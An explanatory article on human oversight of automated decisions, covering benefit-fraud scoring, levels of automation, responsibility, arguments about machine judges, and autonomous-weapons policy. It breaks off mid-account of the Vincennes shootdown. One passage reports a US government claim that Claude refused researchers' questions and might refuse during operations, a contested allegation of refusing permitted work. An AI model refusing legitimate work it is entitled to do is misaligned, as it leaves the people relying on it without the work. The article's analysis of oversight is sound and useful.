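# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of Automated Systems and Responsibility in Their Design

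## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means having a person approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. Organisations rely on it where a machine's error could cause someone to lose money, liberty or life. Examples include software that assesses benefit claims, diagnostic tools in hospitals, cars that steer themselves, weapons that can select targets, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. The practice is older than modern AI, and engineers were already studying how people supervise automatic machinery in the 1970s. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

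Researchers disagree about how much protection a human in the loop provides, and about who should answer for the harm when that person misses a fault in someone else's design. They disagree partly because "in the loop" covers very different arrangements and "responsible" has at least five senses.

### The loop and the person's place in it

The loop in "human in the loop" is a feedback loop, a term from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so each action affects the next reading and therefore the next action. A person is in such a loop when one of the steps depends on them, as when a pilot reads the altimeter, pulls back the stick, and reads the altimeter again. People now use the phrase more loosely, for almost any automated process in which a person has a part.

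An invented example shows how much the human's role can vary. A benefit agency pays housing support to low earners. Each month its software compares the regular pay claimants have declared with the wages employers report, scores each claim for suspected fraud, and flags every claim that scores above a threshold. One claimant is a cleaner who earns £900 every four weeks. She has thirteen paydays a year, so one calendar month contains two. That month her employer reports £1,800 in wages, twice the £900 she truthfully declared, and the software flags her claim.

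With a **human in the loop**, the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it or makes the decision. The flag goes to a caseworker, the reviewer, and the cleaner's payments continue unless the caseworker suspends them.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, software suspends payments while a caseworker watches a running list of the suspensions. She can override any of them, which means replacing or blocking the system's output.

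With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts without anyone checking or monitoring individual decisions. The software suspends the payment and sends the letter. If the cleaner appeals, an official may look at her case after she has gone some weeks without the money.

People are still involved in this last arrangement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases. A manager at the agency who studies the flags once a quarter is doing systemic oversight. She cannot save the cleaner's May payment, but she might notice that flags cluster among people with two paydays in a month, a pattern that a caseworker opening one file at a time could easily miss.

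Writers on weapons use the same three terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applies "in the loop" to robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" to robots whose operator can override them, and "out of the loop" to robots that need no human input. The organisation also counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because their supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's directive instead uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Readers therefore learn fairly little from a label until they know what the person can see and do, and how quickly. For example, an official who watches two thousand benefit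 suspensions scroll past in a night may be described as "on the loop" but supervises them only nominally.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have drawn finer scales. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they described ten levels of automation. Later writers usually condense the original table to something like this:

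| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
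| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it |
| 10 | The computer acts without reference to the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep the person in the loop, and level 6 puts them on the loop. Level 7 is a borderline case that depends on whether the person can still undo the action, and above that the person is largely out of the loop. The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If the caseworker is off sick, the cleaner keeps her payment at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

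SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times, even while the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when it signals. At level 4, the person doesn't need to take over within the set conditions, and level 5 has no such limits.

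A single scale of automation does not show which part of a decision the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The result is partial automation, in which the machine performs some stages and a person performs the rest.

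At the benefit agency, the software gathers the wage records, analyses them by computing a score, and chooses by recommending suspension. The caseworker performs the last stage by pressing the button, and nothing happens until she does, which makes this level 5. But her screen shows only two monthly totals and a score of 87 out of 100. It doesn't show the paydays, which would clear the cleaner, because a developer chose to have the software collect only calendar-month totals at the first stage. The caseworker could telephone the employer, but she has 120 flags to clear in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each.

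A human reviewer may have the formal power to decide but almost always follow the machine without independent judgement, which makes the process automated in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), using the academic term "quasi-automation". Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly.

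The EDPS describes a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017. The tool sorted people by their risk of reoffending, and officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the score. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 98 times. Automation bias would appear in the other two cases, where the tool is wrong.

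### Three jobs under one name

People also expect different things of a human in the loop depending on where they learned the phrase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions.

In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm by watching automatic controls and stepping in when something goes wrong. This kind of work was already spreading to other industries when the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

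In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person's job is to authorise strikes. A strike is a grave act, and someone must order it. The person's approval matters even if the machine makes no errors, because the point is that a human gave it.

In machine learning, the human in the loop supplies data by labeling examples or correcting outputs. Developers use this data to train the next version of the system. This work can be worthwhile without helping the person whose case is being reviewed.

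When the caseworker clicks "confirm", she can be doing all three jobs at once. She makes the last check against a wrongful suspension, gives the suspension the agency's authority, and may add the cleaner's file to the training data as a confirmed example of fraud. If she confirms without looking, the check fails, and a later version of the software may be more likely to flag workers paid every four weeks. A deployer can also truthfully claim to have a human in the loop when the human only labels data, so evaluating the claim requires knowing which job the person does.

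With AI agents, the same person wants the task done and must supervise how the agent does it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that users currently do almost all of it. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and this claim is a judgement about current products rather than a measured result.

### Senses of responsibility

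Suppose the caseworker confirms the flag and the cleaner falls behind with her rent. Several people are responsible in one sense or another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. For automated decisions, it helps to treat the duty to explain as a fifth sense.

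**Causal responsibility** means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The developer's choice of monthly totals, the agency's threshold, the employer's pay cycle, the caseworker's click and the software itself all pass this test.

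**Role responsibility** consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The developer's role includes testing the software, and the caseworker's includes checking flags. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to examine every file thoroughly and also clear 120 a day fails at least the last two criteria.

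**Blameworthiness**, or whether someone deserves blame, is the central form of moral responsibility here. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical AI, treats causal responsibility as generally necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. For example, the employer who pays wages every four weeks helped to cause the suspension but did nothing wrong.

**Answerability** is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. The agency owes the cleaner an explanation even if nobody there was careless. The caseworker may be unable to give one because she cannot see how the score came about.

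**Liability** is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can fall on a party who deserves no blame. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability too, but *What's my role?* makes an exception for vicarious responsibility, which a party can bear without having helped cause the harm. A familiar example is an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence.

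Blame has the strictest requirements of the five. Philosophers dispute the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, known or been in a position to know the possible consequences of their action, and been free to act otherwise.

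Automated systems tend to divide these conditions among different people. The caseworker made the final causal contribution, but she did not know about the pay cycle, and her daily target left her little freedom to find out. The developer was free to collect data on paydays but never saw the cleaner's file. Neither is automatically excused, because ignorance is an excuse only for what a person could not reasonably have known, and a developer of wage-checking software could have asked how often employers pay.

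Real cases involve many more people. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier accident reports, and concluded it was hard to place the blame on any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It does not show that nobody deserved blame, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

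Designers and deployers can exploit this difficulty, or drift into it, in two ways. One is to leave the decision to the machine. The agency removes the caseworker, lets the software suspend payments, and tells the cleaner that the system found a discrepancy. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person. So if the agency assigns responsibility to the software, no one bears it, even though people chose the threshold and the monthly totals.

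The other way is to blame the reviewer for the machine's faults. The agency keeps the caseworker, announces that a human makes every decision, and records the wrongful suspension as her mistake. The EDPS warns against using a human this way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe the underlying defect as oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The caseworker may well have been careless with the cleaner's file, but disciplining her would not stop the software from collecting wages by calendar month.

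## Are there decisions a machine should never make?

Software that took account of paydays would have cleared the cleaner. But some writers argue that people should make certain decisions even when a machine would get them right. Others think the choice between person and machine should depend on which produces better results.

### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Some users believed the program was intelligent, and their reaction greatly worried him (Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). A decade later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to make judicial or psychiatric judgements. He granted that they might sometimes reach the correct answer, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

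Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain, a point he repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) after McCarthy, an AI researcher, reviewed his book harshly. But he thought a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a human being's. On this view, a machine could know every precedent and still lack what a judge learns from living among people.

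The two men also disagreed about psychotherapy by machine. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could see no objection if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does terrible harm. He said that surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into a patient, but that many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves the same way.

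Some of these arguments would hold longer than others. If machine intelligence is necessarily alien, the prohibition is permanent. But Weizenbaum also wrote that we ought not *now* to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because we do not *now* know how to make them wise, and that prohibition could lapse if we learn how. His fear about therapy is a prediction about how patients will come to see themselves, which researchers could test, but he offered it as a belief supported by an analogy.

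### Moor's reply

The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had tried to settle by argument a question that called for evidence. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) began by showing that computers do make decisions. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula as it played. It eventually beat a champion. Moor counted this as real decision-making because the program evaluated its options, unlike someone flipping a coin. He also did not think decisions require consciousness, since drivers make complex ones in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

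Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, and argued that people confuse the two when they object that a computer's users are the ones deciding. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one has the power to make them, which comes from an election. An organisation can similarly give a computer the power to decide. A computer can also have this power without the ability, as the agency's software does if it suspends payments by itself using data that cannot show paydays.

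According to Moor, how to establish a computer's ability to make decisions depends on the kind of decision. Under **clear standards**, each decision is plainly right or wrong, as with a bet on a horse. A track record is then usually enough, and a bettor who keeps winning hardly needs to explain how. Under **fuzzy standards**, as in choosing a career or grading a paper, people cannot easily agree on which decisions were correct, so the reasons given for a decision matter more.

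Moor thought computers could meet this second kind of test too. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could show a doctor how it reached a recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though they sometimes disagreed with each other about the right treatment.

Moor argued against Weizenbaum that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A computer never has an infection, but it may still be good at deciding how to treat one. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean a computer's internal workings or the justifications it gives. Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably support a legal ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

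This is a good reply to "always and necessarily", because a single possible counterexample is enough. It is a weaker reply to the worry about therapy, which concerns how being treated by even a competent machine affects patients. Moor's test for fuzzy decisions also has a weakness, which is hard to see in the case of MYCIN because the same rules produced its recommendations and explained them. A system that generates its explanations separately could offer excellent reasons that played no part in its decision. Berry notes that the reasoning of systems such as ChatGPT is often opaque, so a persuasive justification from one of them is weaker evidence of competence than Moor's example suggests.

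### Three rules that Moor rejected

Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide. Moor considered three general rules for limiting computers and rejected each with a case where following it would leave people worse off.

Moor considered the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. He saw its appeal, because people enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make life worse. But he thought that if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people could, the lives saved and suffering avoided would be a powerful reason to let it decide.

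Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. He argued that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space voyages, is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it could justify some loss of competence. His examples are persuasive partly because the people doing the work benefit. At the benefit agency, automation would spare the caseworker some tedium, but claimants would bear the extra errors. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, a paper on operators who become complacent about their computers, proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions. Except in special circumstances, it would allow algorithmic tools only if they are significantly better than humans.

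*Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.* Moor thought this the most reasonable of the three, but answered it with a hypothetical in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers would greatly reduce the toll, and the accident rate soars when people override the computer. There would then be a strong moral case for preventing them from overriding it.

The argument depends on how we measure the harm done by overrides. People are likely to take the wheel when the road already looks dangerous, so crashes might be common after overrides even if the overrides helped. Suppose that drivers override the computer 1,000 times and 30 crashes follow. That rate may be much higher than the rate on ordinary journeys, but if the computer would have crashed 50 times in the same situations, the drivers prevented 20 crashes. Moor's conclusion follows only if the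 computer, left alone, would have done better than the drivers.

Moor rejected all three rules and proposed judging computer decision-making by its consequences in each situation. His one absolute limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He had in mind goals such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth. We judge other decisions by these goals and have no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. He argued that because we want computers to serve our goals, we should not let them replace those goals with others, such as the welfare of computers at human expense.

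Within that limit, Moor said people must keep asking two questions. What is the computer's competence, and how has it been demonstrated? And given our goals and values, why is it better to use a computer here than a person? He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Asking the first question would reveal that the computer's only demonstrated competence was sorting staff by length of service, and asking the second would make the managers defend the layoff.

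Moor called this a continuing responsibility because a computer cannot itself bear moral or legal responsibility, and because economic pressure can discourage people from asking. Weizenbaum had similarly complained in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that a technological mentality replaces "is it good?" with "will it work?" Moor and Weizenbaum agreed that people must ask both questions, but disagreed about whether good enough answers could ever justify a machine judge.

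### Transferring authority without abdicating

People often hand over decisions without doing anything wrong. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice, for example, has not given up her autonomy. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) asked when relying on computers is a similarly rational transfer of authority and when it is an irresponsible abdication. He concluded that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised, and to revoke the authority if necessary.

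Kuflik's principle is compatible with Moor's driving case. A passenger may have no way to override the car, but a regulator studies crash records and can order the whole fleet off the road. Similarly, the benefit agency could let its software suspend payments without a reviewer and still not abdicate, provided that a manager regularly examined the results and could switch the system off. If nobody ever checked how the system was performing, the agency would abdicate even if a caseworker confirmed every flag. The manager's reviews would come too late for the cleaner's May payment, though, and Kuflik's principle does not settle how many such losses are acceptable between reviews.

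Kuflik added that people magnify their fallibility if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the programming. Suppose the agency's developers had learned about pay patterns from veteran caseworkers, and the agency then dismissed all those caseworkers. If employers later changed how they paid people, there might be nobody left who could recognise the problem.

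Kuflik also thought that some tasks are unsuitable for anyone else to do for you, such as choosing a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword. The computer's reliability doesn't matter here, since it would be just as odd to have another person do your crossword. Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, argued more broadly that the value of many goods depends on how people produce them, especially on the human contribution. There are many exceptions. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick contrast Lenman's view with waste disposal, home cleaning and personal hygiene, where people may prefer not to have another person around.

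These arguments are convincing about gifts and crosswords, but they are harder to apply to official decisions. A present means more because a friend chose it, whereas a housing payment covers the same rent whoever approved it. To extend Lenman's point to courts and benefit offices, we would have to show that judgement by a person is itself part of what we owe claimants and defendants.

### Do people have a right to a human decision?

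The philosopher John Tasioulas defends a qualified right of this kind. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says it is a massive "if" whether AI could produce better decisions. Even if it could, he says, we would have to ask whether it could justify and answer for its decisions, and whether those decisions could involve the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another.

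Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops the claim through the idea of recognition respect, the respect due to people simply as human moral agents. She argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, the judge should personally endorse the sentence, aware of what it means for that defendant. An AI system might arrive at the same sentence, but it could not take responsibility for imposing it. Susienka therefore thinks something is missing even when every sentence is correct. Her complaint differs from worries about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one seems blameworthy. She thinks those who hand over the decisions also lose something, because people who no longer have to apply a harsh law may stop asking whether it is right.

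She applies the right only to some high-stakes decisions, especially where a doctor, judge or fellow citizen already has duties to the person affected. She treats weapons and driverless cars as separate problems.

This debate mixes two ideas that support different conclusions. One is that someone must be able to answer for a decision. An official could answer for a decision made by software, much as the head of a department answers for the decisions of junior staff, if the official understood the reasons well enough to defend them. This idea supports having intelligible systems and a named official. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, arguing that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration and that violations of those duties count heavily against opaque systems.

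Recognition requires more, because the person deciding a case must attend to it. But a caseworker with four minutes, two monthly totals and a score cannot do this. Susienka herself doubts that the power to override the machine is enough, since reviewers face pressure to go along with it. A right to a human decision therefore means little without a right to some of that person's time, which makes it expensive to honour.

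Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, but her claim that probability reveals nothing about an individual case is too strong. A doctor bases a prognosis on earlier patients, and an experienced caseworker who distrusts a doubled wage is generalising too. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue, more defensibly, that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. The caseworker can at least ask the cleaner what happened and look at her payslips.

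The most serious objection is that a human decision may be worse. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered four justifications for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machines' failure to give individual and reasoned consideration, and wider harm to society. He found that none justified a general right. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision, but his conclusion is closer to the opposite.

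Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people decide where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Families whose defective pipes are missed gain little from knowing that a person made the decision.

Bias makes the objection stronger. Suppose caseworkers are more likely to suspend honest claimants who have foreign-sounding names. Those claimants get a human decision, but the caseworkers don't treat them as moral equals, with the respect that the right to a human decision is supposed to protect.

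But the objection works only if the machine really is better. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) points out that computer systems often inherit bias from the past human decisions used to build them. Huq also retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. No one discovered the error until a conscientious person looked into the result.

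Letting people appeal a machine's decision to a human does not always reduce errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers gave way, the appeals would add errors, mostly in favour of the rich.

Suppose the agency's software would wrongly suspend payments to 100 of 10,000 claimants, and its caseworkers would wrongly suspend payments to 300. If a human had to decide every case, 200 more people would wrongly lose their payments, and it is hard to see how appealing to their dignity would justify that to them. Letting each claimant choose a human decision, after hearing about the higher risk, would be easier to defend.

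The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Huq would exclude machines from decisions that require ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, and from those with no good measurable outcome to predict. That leaves the problem of telling which decisions are morally charged.

### Who sets the values?

Moor thought his limit would leave computers with a wide range of decisions, because people rarely change their basic goals. But the limit also covers priorities among those goals, and software routinely sets or applies such priorities, for example through an error threshold.

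Suppose that the agency's fraud score is an accurate probability, *p*, that a claim is fraudulent. Let *C* be the harm of suspending an honest claimant and *F* the harm of paying a fraudulent one. Suspending the payment does less expected harm than paying it when (1 − *p*) × *C* is smaller than *p* × *F*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *F*)

A threshold of 80% therefore treats suspending one honest person as four times as bad as paying one fraudulent claim. At 95% the ratio is nineteen to one, and at 50% the two errors count equally. The cleaner, who scored 87, loses her payment at the 80% threshold but keeps it at 95%. An engineer who tells the software to make as few errors as possible has in effect chosen 50%, perhaps without anyone discussing how bad each error is.

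Susienka gives a similar example from lending. A bank may protect its money by tuning its system to avoid borrowers who might default, but this makes the system less accurate because it turns away some who would have repaid. She also discusses COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Its false positives were more common for black people and its false negatives for white people. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka observes that much depends on which conception of fairness one uses. More data would not settle which conception is right.

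A defender of Moor could reply that people still set the priorities in all these cases, and the machine merely applies them. That is a fair reply if an official has decided that a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, and the software only calculates the 80% threshold from that. But the 80% may have been a default setting, or the result of a training procedure that nobody examined. In that case no person chose the priority, and it is a stretch to say that the computer did. Moor's limit forbids a computer to decide our values, but it gives no guidance for cases where values take effect without anyone deciding them.

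Moor also wrote of "our" goals as if people broadly shared them. Taxpayers and claimants may agree that fraud and wrongful suspension are both bad and still disagree about how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Susienka proposes using public deliberation to settle which decisions should stay with humans, and thresholds in public systems could be settled the same way.

The problem grows as tasks become more open-ended. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene gives the example of a walking robot whose operator doesn't choose where each foot lands, but has decided to leave footsteps to the robot. An employer who asks someone to solve a problem relies on many more assumptions, for example that the employee won't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. Greene asks, "how do you delegate anything without delegating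 everything?" A machine that has to trade one unstated assumption against another is setting priorities, whether or not anyone meant it to.

Some designers try to reserve these decisions for people. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. A person sets one of the model's main parameters, can veto its results, and can examine why it reached them, because its weights are directly readable. The validation used an artificial population, so it does not show how the system would work with real applicants. The ban on rejection may also protect people less than it seems to. If the model orders the queue and the aid runs out before reviewers reach the end, the people at the bottom get none, even though nobody rejected them.

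## Must a person approve the use of lethal force?

People insist most strongly on human approval for decisions to kill, because a death, unlike a wrongly stopped benefit payment, cannot be put right. Yet armed forces have for decades used weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, mostly to stop incoming missiles. The debate is therefore about which weapons may do this, against what targets, and when a person must decide.

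### Selecting and engaging a target

US military planners break an attack into six steps, which they call a kill chain: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it, engage it (use force against it), and assess the result. Machines have long done much of the finding and tracking. The controversy is about selection (choosing a particular object or person to attack) and engagement.

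Suppose an army sends an armed drone against enemy tanks. An operator could study the drone's video and approve each shot, which puts her in the loop. She could instead pick out one column of tanks and let the drone time its shots and steer its missiles, in which case she has still selected the targets. Or a commander could send the drone over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, programmed to attack any tank of a certain model, so that the drone selects the targets. An officer who can watch the drone and call it off is on the loop, but if the enemy jams the radio link, no one can call it off and everyone is out of the loop.

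The commander who orders the two-hour search has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but he doesn't know which tanks the drone will find or what their crews will be doing. One crew may be climbing out with their hands up. His own side may have captured another tank and be driving it home. Unless the drone can recognize such cases, it will kill people it shouldn't. The longer the search and the busier the area, the more can change between his decision and the shot.

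### What US policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The policy, set out in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. The directive sets out how to get such weapons approved rather than banning them.

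Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before forces field them. Among other things, they check that the weapon has passed a legal review and that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. These officials exercise human judgement about the weapon, but they do so long before anyone could know that a particular tank crew is surrendering.

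Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review because they engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. The drone sent against one column would therefore be exempt, while the drone sent to search the ten-kilometre square would need the review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are also exempt if they target military equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

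Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns. The directive's effect depends largely on who interprets "appropriate". One general might read it as requiring approval of every strike near a town, another might accept the two-hour search, and both could claim to comply.

Pentagon planners expect to move towards more autonomy. In April 2026 they approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. The doctrine describes a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. It says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and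 legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

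### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, wanted a stricter limit in its contract than the directive sets. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the company objected to autonomous weapons because it did not believe today's frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and thought such use would endanger US troops and civilians. Like Weizenbaum's remark about what we do not *now* know how to do, this objection would lapse if the models became good enough, since it does not rest on the principle that only people may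 decide to kill.

After negotiations broke down, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. Anthropic replied that the designation was unlawful retaliation for its stance.

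In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one designation was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly, but on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one. The majority held that the government needed only a reasonable concern about risk, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic had asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later. The challenge was still open in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation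 Upheld* (2026). These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they will not settle whether a weapon may kill without a person's approval.

### What states want from the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, 128 countries agreed to spend two years working out rules on lethal autonomous weapons but did not agree to make the rules legally binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN Secretary-General had wanted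 a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Most states want to go further than the conference did. In October, 163 of them backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had asked for treaty negotiations limited to one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

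Russia, the United States and Israel led the resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States have long argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use, but it contains no explicit rule that a person must approve each attack.

The ICRC's proposal would not require a person to approve the use of lethal force either. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A drone that seeks out people to attack would be illegal, while a gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets could stay in service under conditions.

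### Vincennes and Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner, but people decided to fire. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and crew members told the captain that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

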